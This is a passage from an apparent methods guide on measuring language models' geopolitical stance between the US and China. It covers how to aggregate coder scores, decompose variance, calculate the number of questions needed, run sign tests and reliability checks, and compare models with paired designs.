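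The item response model assumes that coders are right on average once it has adjusted for thresholds. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that it largely assumes away any other systematic bias. If five model judges all score answers 0.3 points too high, the item response model will not correct the error, because the judges agree with one another.

### The case against the mean

Many expert surveys report the average rating. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, argue that the average is often the wrong summary. Their clearest example is the French National Front in the Chapel Hill data. On a scale of economic policy from 0 (left) to 10 (right), most experts placed the party at either around 2 to 3 or around 8 to 10. Its mean rating was centre-right, where the fewest experts had placed it. Poland's Civic Platform had a similar mean, but the experts who rated it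 agreed that it was centre-right.

The split over the National Front could arise even among well-informed experts. Lindstädt and colleagues suggest how this can happen when experts place a populist far-right party on an economic scale. Most see its economic policies as right-wing, while others notice, also correctly, that state intervention and subsidies are traditionally left-wing.

A second problem arises at the ends of a scale, where coders can only err towards the centre, so the mean moves towards the centre as their errors grow. Suppose an answer's true position is +2, the top of the scale, and three coders perceive it as +1, +2 and +3. Their perceptions average +2, but the third coder can only record +2, so the mean of the scores is 1.67. The median, the middle score when all are in order, is still +2. Coders who choose the midpoint when they are unsure shift the mean even further towards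 the centre.

To see how much this matters, Lindstädt and colleagues simulated panels of 5, 10, 15 and 20 experts rating 100 imaginary parties, whose known positions were spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each expert shifted and stretched the scale differently and made random errors, and the researchers rounded each rating to a whole number from 0 to 10. They repeated this 1,000 times and measured how well the combined ratings matched the true positions. In a second version, which imitates the split over the National Front, some experts saw some of the extreme parties on the opposite side of the scale, so that a party at 8 looked like a party at 2.

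| Summary | Ordinary errors | Some experts see a mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | consistently underestimates the truth | greatly underestimates it |
| Median | nearly perfect with any number of experts | underestimates it, but much less |
| Mode (most common rating) | best with 15 experts, overestimates with more | underestimates it, but much less |

With more experts, the results varied less from one simulation to the next, but the mean stayed just as biased towards the centre. Similarly, asking more questions does not correct a judge's bias.

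The choice between mean, median and mode also matters for real data. Lindstädt and colleagues compared them on three policy dimensions in the Chapel Hill surveys of 1999, 2002, 2006 and 2010. Replacing the mean with the median or the mode changed the order of at least two parties in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the survey and the dimension. They also repeated a published analysis of whether citizens notice when parties change their position on Europe. The estimated effect fell from 0.26 with the mean to 0.15 with the median and 0.11 with the mode, and was no longer statistically significant with either. The median and mode estimates also allowed for uncertainty in the expert ratings, so switching from the mean is not the only reason they were less certain.

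### The case against the median

Other simulations favour item response models over simple averages. In Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, the models did better when experts differed in their reliability and their use of the scale, and they generally still performed well when experts did not differ.

Marquardt and Pemstein (2021), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, added the median to the comparison. They simulated ratings under several assumptions about how experts turn perceptions into scores, and measured how close each method came to the true values. The mean did about as well as the best item response models when experts made small errors, but worse than those models when the errors were large. The median did poorly under most assumptions.

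The two teams reach different conclusions about the median partly because their simulations distribute the true positions differently. Lindstädt and colleagues spread them evenly over a scale with fixed ends, so many parties lie near an end, where the mean does worst. When Marquardt and Pemstein also spread the true values evenly, the median came out slightly ahead in one case, where errors were small and experts shifted and stretched the scale in a regular way, but it still did badly in the other cases.

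One reason is that the median of a few whole-number ratings is coarse. In V-Dem's ratings of Turkey, the mean shows freedom from political killings improving gradually between 1980 and 2001, while the median shows a single jump in 1990. On a five-point scale, one expert's change of mind doesn't affect the median unless it shifts the middle rating, and then the median moves by half a point or a whole point.

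Marquardt and Pemstein's 2021 comparison is the more useful guide for a stance audit because it tests the methods under more conditions and its simulated data resemble an audit's, with about five coders and a five-point scale. Both researchers help develop V-Dem's model, so their preference for models of that kind is unsurprising. But they also found that a plain average works about as well when coders make small errors, a result that doesn't favour their own method.

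Most audits are too small for an item response model. With two coders and 100 answers, the model would have to estimate 110 unknown numbers from 200 scores: four thresholds and an error size for each coder, plus a true position for each answer. The successful models in the 2021 comparison made estimation easier by assuming that experts on the same country use similar thresholds. Models without such an assumption did worse, probably because they had too little data for each expert.

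A simpler correction is enough for most audits. If coder B's scores on the shared answers average 0.2 below coder A's, the auditor can add 0.1 to all of B's scores and subtract 0.1 from all of A's. This makes their averages on the shared answers equal without deciding which coder is right. An item response model becomes worthwhile when many coders each score hundreds of answers and clearly differ in reliability.

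### Wordings and questions are not a panel of experts

One could extend the methods of expert surveys to an audit by treating its wordings or questions as coders. Five wordings of the Taiwan statement resemble five experts who rate the same case. Like experts, wordings can bias the scores, since a loaded phrase can raise every score, and some produce steadier answers than others.

The comparison with V-Dem's experts fails because they are separate people who work in isolation. Their mistakes are at least partly independent, so many of them cancel out. All five wordings go to the same model, so if it has learned a false claim about Taiwan, or tends to agree with whatever it reads, all five answers are affected.

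Suppose the errors of any two wordings have a correlation of 0.5. Five wordings then reduce the error only as much as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only as much as two. V-Dem's advice about panels of three or fewer therefore doesn't show that four wordings are enough.

What counts as an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor were asking the model, as an expert, how likely a blockade of Taiwan is, a false belief that affects its answers to every wording would be an error. In a stance audit, the effect of that belief on the answers is part of the stance. An effect shared by every wording is still an error if the test itself causes it, for example by using an answer format that users never see.

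Treating questions as coders is a worse mistake, because the spread among coders is mostly error, while much of the spread among questions is what the auditor wants to describe. When two experts give the same country a 1 and a 4, at least one of them has misjudged it or reads the scale differently. But when a model scores +1.8 on Taiwan and -1.0 on the role of the dollar, both scores can be right, because its answers may favour the United States on one issue and China on the other.

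An item response model can't detect the difference. V-Dem's version gives less weight to experts whose ratings follow a different pattern from everyone else's. If an auditor applied it to questions, it could treat the dollar question as a poor measure of a general preference for the United States and give it very little weight. The average would rise towards +0.75, and the method would have removed the clearest evidence that the language model sometimes favours China.

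Item response models can use thousands of pupils' answers to the same exam to show which questions separate strong pupils from weak ones. If an auditor put the same questions to many language models, a similar analysis could show which questions separate them along a single scale from pro-Chinese to pro-American. It would not supply the weights for an overall score.

### When more observations bring more certainty

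Lindstädt and colleagues go further and deny that asking more experts makes a researcher more certain of a party's true position, which seems to undermine the idea of counting questions. If researchers drew experts at random, a larger panel would give a more precise estimate of average expert opinion, but that average could still differ from the party's position because experts can make the same mistakes. They contrast this with an opinion poll, where the pollster wants to know the public's average view.

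The objection applies fully to the people and models that score an audit's answers. If a hundred judges give an answer +1, the auditor learns precisely how such judges read it, but this doesn't prove that the answer favours the United States. The auditor could avoid the objection by instead measuring how a defined group of readers, such as American and Chinese students, would score the answer on average. Adding readers from that group would then make the estimate more certain, as in a poll.

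The objection does not apply to questions if the audit aims to measure the model's average behaviour. The average stance is the mean score over the issue range, so there is no separate, hidden position that all the questions could mismeasure in the same way. If the auditor draws the questions at random from that range, an audit is like an opinion poll with questions in place of people.

The objection applies again when the auditor claims something beyond average behaviour. More questions can settle whether the model's answers to questions of this kind lean towards China, but calling the model biased also requires a neutral point, which even 10,000 questions will not provide.

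### Ten answers at opposite ends

Suppose an auditor has ten scores, five of -2 and five of +2. The mean is 0, and so is the median, because with an even number of scores the median is the midpoint of the middle two, here -2 and +2. Ten neutral answers, each scored 0, would give the same mean and median. Only the standard deviation differs, at 2.1 for the split scores and 0 for the neutral ones.

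If one of the answers changes from -2 to +2, the mean rises to +0.4 and the median to +2. The median would then indicate that the model strongly favours the United States, although four of its ten answers strongly favour China. So the median can still mislead when there is a split like the one over the National Front. When scores are evenly divided between the two ends, the median falls in the middle, where there are no answers, or a single answer can move it from one end to the other.

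What the auditor should report depends on where the ten scores come from:

| The ten scores are | What the split suggests | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| runs of one prompt | chance decides which side a user sees | the split |
| wordings of one question | the phrasing decides the side | the split, and what the two groups of wordings have in common |
| different questions | the model favours each country on some issues | the mean, with the score for each topic |
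| coders' scores for one answer | the coders read the answer or the scale differently | the split, if it remains after a check of the scoring rules |

The mean is the right summary for a claim about the whole issue range, because it reflects how strongly the model leans on each question as well as which side it takes. In the running example, the mean and median of the five questions are both +0.4. If the Taiwan score fell from +1.8 to +0.5, the mean would fall to +0.14, but the median would not change.

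The median is most useful for combining several coders' scores for a single answer when one coder may have made a mistake. If four coders give an answer +1 and a fifth confuses the two ends of the scale and gives it -2, the mean is +0.4 and the median is +1, which is the better estimate of the answer's stance. With only two coders, the median and the mean are identical, so a third person should read any answer on which the coders differ by more than one point.

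A split is worth reporting whenever the scores form two groups with few scores between them. The auditor can check for this by counting the scores at each of the five points on the scale. For the ten answers above, the counts are 5, 0, 0, 0 and 5, so the answers are split evenly between the two extremes even though their average is zero.

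## Calculating the number of questions

The number of questions an audit needs depends on how precise its average has to be and how much the model's scores vary from question to question. Extra questions, wordings, runs and instructions reduce different parts of the error, so the auditor has to estimate those parts separately before choosing what to add.

### The error of an average

A recorded score has the same parts as before, plus an effect of the instruction that many questions share:

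**score = average stance + question effect + wording effect + instruction effect + run-to-run noise**

Suppose the auditor asks Q questions in W wordings each, runs every wording R times, and spreads the questions evenly over I instructions. The average of n independent effects has 1/n of the variance of a single effect. The audit's average contains Q question effects, Q × W wording effects and Q × W × R runs, but only I instruction effects, however many questions there are. Variances of independent effects add, so:

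**error variance = question variance/Q + wording variance/(QW) + run variance/(QWR) + instruction variance/I**

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Adding questions reduces the first three terms, adding wordings reduces two of them, and adding runs reduces one. If writing new questions takes no effort, a new question is always a better use of a prompt than another wording or run of an old one.

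### Seven questions or sixty

This calculation uses standard deviations of 0.9 for questions, 0.5 for wordings and 0.3 for runs, and leaves out the instruction for now. These values are illustrative and don't come from a real model. The variances are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.09. The question and wording variances add up to 1.06, close to the variance of 1 among the five questions in the running example. Each of those questions had only one wording, so the example couldn't separate the two effects.

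With seven questions, five wordings of each question and ten runs of each wording, the error variance is 0.81/7 + 0.25/35 + 0.09/350 = 0.123, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. The standard error is 0.35. The multiplier for seven questions is 2.45, so the 95% confidence interval is ±0.86. With sixty questions asked once each, the error variance is 1.15/60 = 0.019, and the interval is ±0.28. The second audit's interval is about a third as wide, and it requires 60 answers instead of 350.

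| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | ±0.99 |
| 7 | 5 | 10 | 350 | ±0.86 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 | ±0.28 |
| 60 | 5 | 10 | 3,000 | ±0.24 |
| 350 | 1 | 1 | 350 | ±0.11 |

Asking the seven questions 343 more times narrows the interval only from ±0.99 to ±0.86, and unlimited wordings and runs would narrow it only to ±0.83.

The auditor can also start from the precision needed. For an interval of ±h with one wording and one run:

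**Q = (1.96/h)² × (question variance + wording variance + run variance)**

For ±0.2, this gives 9.8² × 1.15 = 110.4, or about 111 questions. The multiplier for a sample of this size is slightly above 1.96, which adds two more. Halving the interval quadruples the number of questions, so an interval of ±0.4 requires about 28 and one of ±0.1 about 442.

An audit with an interval of ±0.28 would detect a true lean of 0.28 only about half the time. Chance puts about half of all estimates below the true value, and the intervals around those estimates would include zero. A lean has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.39 with sixty questions, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The seven-question audit would detect a lean of 0.4 only about one time in six.

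In practice, preparing a good question takes more work than paraphrasing one. If it takes c times as much work as writing and running one wording, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the best number of wordings per question as √(c × 0.34/0.81), where 0.34 is the combined variance of wordings and runs. When c is 10, the best number is two. But for the same total work, using two wordings instead of one reduces the error variance by only 7%, so the auditor loses little by using one.

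### The floor set by a shared instruction

Now suppose that changing the shared instruction moves the average with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the whole audit uses one instruction, the formula gains a term of 0.04 that does not shrink as Q grows. Even with unlimited questions, the interval can't be narrower than 1.96 × 0.2, or ±0.39. With sixty questions it is √(0.28² + 0.39²), or ±0.48. The goal of ±0.2, which took 111 questions before, is out of reach until the auditor uses at least four instructions:

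| Instructions | Narrowest possible interval | Interval with 60 questions | Questions needed for ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.39 | ±0.48 | no number is enough |
| 4 | ±0.20 | ±0.34 | about 2,800 |
| 10 | ±0.12 | ±0.30 | 180 |
| 20 | ±0.09 | ±0.29 | 137 |

Using more instructions needn't add any prompts. An auditor with sixty questions and ten instructions can assign each instruction to six questions at random.

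If an auditor leaves out the shared term, the intervals become less reliable as questions are added. In this example, a nominal 95% interval from sixty questions under one instruction would contain the true average about 75% of the time. With 500 questions, it would do so only about 35% of the time, because adding questions narrows the interval but doesn't remove the shift caused by the instruction.

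In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (April 2026), Solomon Messing found the same pattern in simulations and then tested real tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the usual standard error was 57% too small. When models rated texts for political ideology, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 49% of the time, compared with 93% after he allowed for the other sources of error. His planning formula adds two terms to the four above, for question and instruction effects that change with temperature.

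The largest source of error differed between tasks. On MMLU, the choice of questions accounted for 43% of the variance. When three model judges classified 141 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, 44% of the variance came from disagreement about particular answers and about 4% from the wording of the judges' prompt. For that task, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight runs, cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the error by only another 3%.

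Messing also reanalysed a test that is close to a stance audit. Nine people had judged which country, such as the United States or China, each of 50 answers about state institutions favoured. Three model judges then scored the same answers under 45 combinations of judge, prompt and temperature. On average, a combination matched the human majority on 76.3% of answers, with a range of 66% to 84% across combinations. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%, a higher rate than 73% of the single combinations achieved. The gain over the average combination is only about two of the 50 answers. The stronger argument for averaging is that an auditor who picks one combination can't know whether it matches the human majority 66% or 84% of the time.

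### Estimating the parts from a pilot

Generalizability theory divides the calculation into two studies. A *G-study* (generalizability study) estimates each part of the variance from a pilot, and a *D-study* (decision study) then puts these estimates into the error formula to compare possible designs. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, covers several ways to estimate the variances, the simplest of which needs only averages and subtraction.

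Suppose a pilot has 20 questions, three wordings of each and three runs of each wording, all under one instruction. The auditor calculates three variances:

- Among runs of the same prompt, the variance is 0.09. This is the run variance.
- Among the averages of the three wordings of a question, it is 0.28. Each average still contains a third of the run variance, so the wording variance is 0.28 - 0.09/3 = 0.25.
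- Among the 20 question averages, it is 0.90. Each contains a third of the 0.28, so the question variance is 0.90 - 0.28/3 = 0.81.

The auditor needs repeated runs to separate the wording variance from the run variance. With one run per wording, the auditor could estimate only their sum, 0.34. That is enough to plan an audit that asks every question once, because its error depends only on the total variance of the scores, 1.15. The auditor needs the separate variances to decide whether extra wordings or runs are worthwhile.

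The auditor should check that repeated runs produce new answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a service between the researcher and the models was storing replies, so 99.8% of repeated requests initially returned an identical copy. The run variance was therefore zero, which would have made the models look perfectly consistent. Anand detected the copies from the identification number on each reply.

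To measure the instruction variance, the auditor needs a different pilot, such as the earlier one with 20 questions in three wordings under ten instructions. That pilot uses the same 60 statements with every instruction, so differences between questions cancel when the auditor compares the ten averages. If the variance among those averages is 0.0415, and run noise accounts for 0.09/60 = 0.0015 of it, the instruction variance is 0.04. This subtraction assumes that an instruction shifts the answers to every question by the same amount. If it doesn't, the auditor should also subtract the variance those uneven shifts add to the averages, which is easiest with statistical software.

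Messing recommends smaller pilots. In his simulations, 30 questions, two prompt variants and three runs, or 180 calls to a model, were enough to find the largest source of error. With three variants and five runs, or 450 calls, the estimate of prompt sensitivity was off by less than 4% on average. A single pilot can be much further off, because with three instructions the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Messing reports that intervals based on so few variants contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, unless the researcher widens them by simulating new data from the fitted model. A language model wrote his variants by rephrasing one instruction, so he treats the estimated prompt sensitivity as a lower bound. His small pilot is good for deciding what to spend money on, but ten instructions are better for estimating the size of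 the shared error.

The question variance is uncertain too. With 20 pilot questions, the true variance could be about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate, so an audit planned for 111 questions might need between 65 and 235. The auditor should recalculate the interval from the main audit's own scores and add questions if the interval is too wide. They shouldn't keep adding questions to try to make the interval exclude zero, because an auditor who keeps checking for that will eventually find a lean in a neutral model by chance.

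Estimates from one kind of task may not carry over to another. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had models label business texts and found that small choices, such as the prompt's phrasing or the model used, moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They budgeted separately for prompts, repeated samples and models, which is sensible for stance audits too.

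### When question variance drops out

Question variance belongs in the formula only if the audit makes a claim about issues it did not ask about. For a claim about only the seven questions asked, the first term disappears. If the claim covers only the exact prompts, the wording and instruction terms disappear too. The same 350 answers then have three different intervals:

| Claim | No instruction effect | One instruction, standard deviation 0.2 |
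|---|---|---|
| The model's stance over the issue range | ±0.86 | ±0.94 |
| Its stance on these seven questions, however worded | ±0.18 | ±0.43 |
| Its average answer to these exact prompts | ±0.03 | ±0.03 |

A sample from a finite list falls between the first two claims. If the issue range is a published list of 200 questions and the auditor draws 60 at random, question variance adds uncertainty only through the 140 left out. The first term is therefore multiplied by 140/200, and the interval narrows from ±0.28 to ±0.25. If the auditor asks all 200, the first term is zero.

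*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) applies this distinction to tests of accuracy. According to NIST's summary, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √Q) is valid for claims about the wider population of questions but too large for claims about the fixed set. A narrower interval for the fixed set requires several runs of each question, because you can't estimate from a single run how much the answer would vary.

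Keller and colleagues also test a *generalized linear mixed model*, a regression that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every language model together. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. In one comparison, a group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. The table questions differed more from one another, while answers to the argument questions varied more between runs. An auditor with those results would add questions to the table test and could gain more from repeated runs on the argument test.

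### Adjusting for related questions

The formula treats every question as independent, but several questions about Taiwan are likely to get similar scores. If each topic has m questions and the scores of any two questions on the same topic have a correlation of ρ, the questions are worth:

**effective number of questions = Q / (1 + (m - 1)ρ)**

Suppose the sixty questions cover 12 topics with five questions each, and the correlation is 0.25. They count as 60/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 30 independent questions. The multiplier also rises to 2.20 because there are only 12 independent topics. Together, these changes widen the interval from ±0.28 to ±0.43. Adding more questions on the same 12 topics could never raise the count above 12/0.25 = 48 independent questions.

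This adjustment applies if the 12 topics are a sample from a wider range. If they are the whole range and the auditor weights them equally, differences between topics do not add error, and the interval is ±0.24. The unadjusted interval of ±0.28 is wrong in either case.

After scoring the answers, the auditor can calculate the clustered standard error directly. The earlier example had nine questions, five on Taiwan and one on each of four other topics, with a mean score of 1.02. The five Taiwan scores exceed the mean by a total of 3.89. Squaring that total, adding the squares of the other four deviations and dividing by 9² gives 0.25. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.50, compared with 0.34 if the auditor treats all nine questions as independent. The interval runs from -0.37 to +2.42.

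That interval extends above the highest possible score, a sign that five clusters are too few for the method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* simulated clustered questions and found that the only method that worked at every size was a Bayesian model that estimates the average and how much clusters differ at the same time. For a small audit, averaging within each topic first, as in the earlier example, is simpler.

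### When only the direction matters

If the auditor only wants to know which country a model favours more often, they can use an exact *sign test*, which doesn't require any of these variances. The auditor counts the questions on which the model favours each side, then calculates the probability p of a split at least that uneven if the model were equally likely to favour either side on each question. By convention, a p below 0.05 counts as evidence of a preference.

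When all the questions point the same way, p is 2 × (1/2)^Q, where the 2 allows for either country being favoured. Five unanimous questions give 0.0625, which is not quite low enough, and six give 0.031. A single exception raises p considerably. If six out of seven questions point the same way, p is 2 × (7 + 1)/128 = 0.125. In the running example, four of the five questions favour the United States, so p is 0.375.

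| Questions that favour the other side | Smallest total that gives p < 0.05 | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.049 |

With sixty questions, 39 scores on one side are enough to pass the test. These figures assume that the questions are independent, so six questions about Taiwan that all score the same way don't count as six independent measurements of a model's stance on US-China rivalry. Repeated runs and rewordings of a question don't count as extra questions either. The test also leaves out questions with a neutral score, so the auditor should report how many there were. A model that favours the United States on six questions and is neutral on 54 passes the test, even though it is mostly neutral.

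The sign test doesn't account for how strongly the model leans. If six questions score +1 and a seventh scores -0.1, p is still 0.125, but the ordinary confidence interval for the mean runs from +0.46 to +1.23. That interval assumes the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Seven questions are too few to confirm this, and these seven scores don't fit that shape. The auditor could report both results and describe the evidence as suggestive.

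The auditor needs an interval made for small samples to estimate the share of issues on which the model favours one side. The usual formula for a proportion gives an interval of zero width when all the answers agree, so six pro-American answers out of six would put the share at exactly 100%, with no margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested such formulas on 80,000 simulated right-or-wrong tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, also did badly. The paper recommends the *Wilson interval*, available in standard software, or a simple Bayesian interval.

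For six matching answers out of six, the Wilson interval runs from 61% to 100%. The exact *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which the paper describes as wider than necessary, runs from 54% to 100%. For five out of five, the Wilson interval starts at 57% and the exact one at 48%, so five matching answers show a majority under the Wilson interval but not under the exact one. A model with no preference would give five matching answers 6.25% of the time, slightly more often than the 5% an auditor normally accepts. The exact interval is safer when a headline depends on a few questions.

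### Reliability for telling models apart

A different calculation applies when the auditor wants to rank many models from most pro-Chinese to most pro-American. Here *reliability* has a narrower technical meaning. It is the share of the variation in the models' average scores that comes from real differences between the models. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how it grows with the number of questions:

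**reliability = Qr / (1 + (Q - 1)r)**

Here, r is the average correlation between two questions across models. It is high if models that score high on one question also tend to score high on others. With r = 0.2, a reliability of 0.8 takes 16 questions, since 16 × 0.2/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2/4 = 0.8. With r = 0.1, it takes 36. As the test gets longer, each added question raises reliability by less. In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab, a test with 50 questions has a reliability of 0.80, which rises to 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200.

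Sixteen questions may be too few to establish one model's stance, even when their reliability is high. Reliability compares the error in the scores with the distance between models, so it can be high when the scores are imprecise but the models are far apart. Suppose the models' true stances have a standard deviation of 0.54, and each question adds the variance of 1.15 from before, independently for each model. The correlation between questions is then 0.2, and 16 questions give a reliability of 0.8. But the interval around each model's score is still ±0.57, so a model that scores +0.4 could lean towards China.

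Reliability can also be low when the intervals are narrow. With 113 questions, each score has an interval of ±0.2. If the models' true stances differ by a standard deviation of only 0.05, the reliability is 0.2. The auditor then knows each model's stance fairly well, and knows that the models are too similar to rank.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much a reliability coefficient depends on what is being scored. A model judge checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists. The average correlation between checklist points was 0.098, for which the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.52. The coefficient calculated from the judge's verdicts was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 calculated from the correct verdicts. Zhu then simulated sets of answers that differed more or less in quality, keeping the judge's error rate at 4.7%, and the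 coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Similarly, an auditor could raise a question set's reliability just by adding a few extreme models to the comparison, so a reliability figure is hard to interpret without the list of models and the spread of their scores.

### The limit set by a single judge

For open answers, the Spearman–Brown formula can overestimate reliability. If one model judge scores every answer and is biased in favour of some models, part of the correlation between questions comes from that bias. Adding questions then makes the ranking more repeatable only with the same judge.

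Anand measured this with 350,000 judgments of the quality of chatbot answers. On three existing question sets, 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) answered the questions, and nine judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, three times each. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability across judges approaches a ceiling:

**ceiling = variance between models / (variance between models + variance in how judges favour particular models)**

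The ceiling on reliability doesn't depend on the number of questions. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation tasks, the ceiling was 0.60, and an evaluator would need 25 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions. These figures are pessimistic because the nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the ceiling was 0.798 and five judges were enough. On the other two existing sets, the six current judges had ceilings of 0.83 and 0.92.

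The scoring method mattered as much as the number of judges. When Anand replaced a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to three. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.99, though this test covered only 11 systems. This method also introduced a new error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. An auditor of geopolitical stance can't assume the same figures, since judges may disagree more about politics than about quality. But the auditor can add a similar term, judge variance/J for J judges, to the error formula, and should improve the scoring rules before adding hundreds more questions.

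### Can a short question set do the same work?

Test designers have long shortened exams by keeping the questions that best separate strong candidates from weak ones. An auditor could similarly keep the questions on which language models differ most. Anand tried this with tasks for chatbots, using a separate judge to select the questions. In a small pilot, the selected questions raised the variance between systems from 0.003 to 0.70.

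In the main study, the selected set ranked systems more reliably than MT-Bench because its questions spread the systems further apart, but it also made each score noisier. With 30 questions and one judge, its reliability was 0.70, compared with 0.46 for MT-Bench. But two systems had to differ by 1.24 points before the difference could be distinguished from noise, compared with 0.63 points on MT-Bench.

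A worse drawback for a stance audit is that selection, like filtering scenarios, changes what the average describes. If models disagree about Taiwan but not about tariffs, selection removes the tariff questions, and no standard error formula can correct for that. The short set may still help find models worth auditing in full.

A short set of questions, like a long one, needs stratified sampling to represent the issue range. If an earlier audit put a long list to many models, the auditor can also look for a subset whose average predicts the full list's average. The auditor should test that prediction on models that weren't used to choose the subset, since a new model may have an unusual pattern of answers. Even a perfect prediction only reproduces the long list's result, so if that list had sixty questions, its uncertainty of ±0.28 about the wider issue range still applies to a subset of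 ten.

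## Comparing models and developers

Most headlines about geopolitical stance compare one model with another. If both models answer the same questions, an auditor can often establish the gap between them without knowing which side either one favours. Suppose the auditor in the running example puts the five questions to a second model:

| Question | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
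| Taiwan | +1.8 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chip export controls | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| South China Sea | +0.4 | -0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tariffs | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Role of the dollar | -1.0 | -1.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean | +0.4 | -0.1 | 0.5 |

The 95% confidence interval is -0.84 to +1.64 for model A and -1.32 to +1.12 for model B. Both models lean furthest towards the United States on Taiwan and furthest towards China on the dollar, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of the variation between questions. The interval for the mean difference is +0.08 to +0.92. If model B had answered five different questions with the same mean and spread of scores, that interval would be -0.95 to +1.95.

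For two models whose scores vary equally from question to question:

**variance of a paired difference = 2 × variance × (1 - correlation)**

The correlation is high when the two models score high and low on the same questions. Here it is 0.94, which is unusually high.

Both models should also get the same wordings and instructions, on the same days. An instruction that shifts both models' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them, but models don't always react the same way. In Guey and colleagues' 2026 results, Mistral tended to agree with statements and Qwen tended to disagree. When only the pro-American statements are counted, Mistral scores 2.52 points closer to the United States than Qwen does, but on the pro-Chinese statements it scores 0.98 points closer to China than Qwen does. Comparing two models therefore requires reversed pairs of statements as much as auditing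 one model does.

### How many questions a gap needs

Miller derives a formula for the number of questions that will detect a given gap. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% false alarm rate, and one run per question, it comes to:

**questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × variance × (1 - correlation) / gap²**

With the variance of 1.15 from the previous section, a gap of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 7.84 × 0.92/0.09 = 80.1, which rounds up to 81 questions. With no correlation, it gives 201 questions.

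| Correlation | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 201 | 73 |
| 0.3 | 316 | 141 | 51 |
| 0.6 | 181 | 81 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 91 | 41 | 15 |

The smallest figures should be about two higher, because small samples need a larger multiplier. An auditor who gave the two models different questions would need 201 for each model, or 402 in all.

Extra runs can help more in a comparison than in an audit of one model, because pairing cancels question effects but not run-to-run noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both sources of variation across more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on tests with right answers, and found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the variation in a paired difference. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison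 and by 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many runs reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

The gain is smaller in the running example, where the run variance is only 0.09. Four runs per question reduce the requirement from 81 questions to 69. But for two versions of one model with a correlation of 0.9, run noise makes up most of the variance of the difference, and four runs reduce the requirement from 21 questions to 9.

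### Estimating the correlation

The auditor can give both models the same 20 pilot questions and calculate the correlation between their scores. A simpler method is to calculate the variance of the differences between the two models' scores on each question, which replaces 2 × variance × (1 - correlation) in the formula.

A pilot of 20 questions gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the pilot correlation is 0.6, the true one could plausibly be from 0.21 to 0.82, so the main audit might need between 36 and 158 questions. With 50 pilot questions, that range narrows to between 50 and 124. Without a pilot, 0.5 is a reasonable guess for the correlation. Wang found that on many tests the variance of a paired difference is about equal to the variance of one model's scores, which is what a correlation of 0.5 implies. At that correlation, the audit would need 101 questions for a gap of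 0.3, though nobody has shown that Wang's finding holds for stance.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check whether its method still reports a gap. Auditors could use the same check.

Pairing doesn't cancel a judge's preference for one of the models. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the smallest difference Anand could have detected between two systems was still 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the question set.

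### Ranking many models

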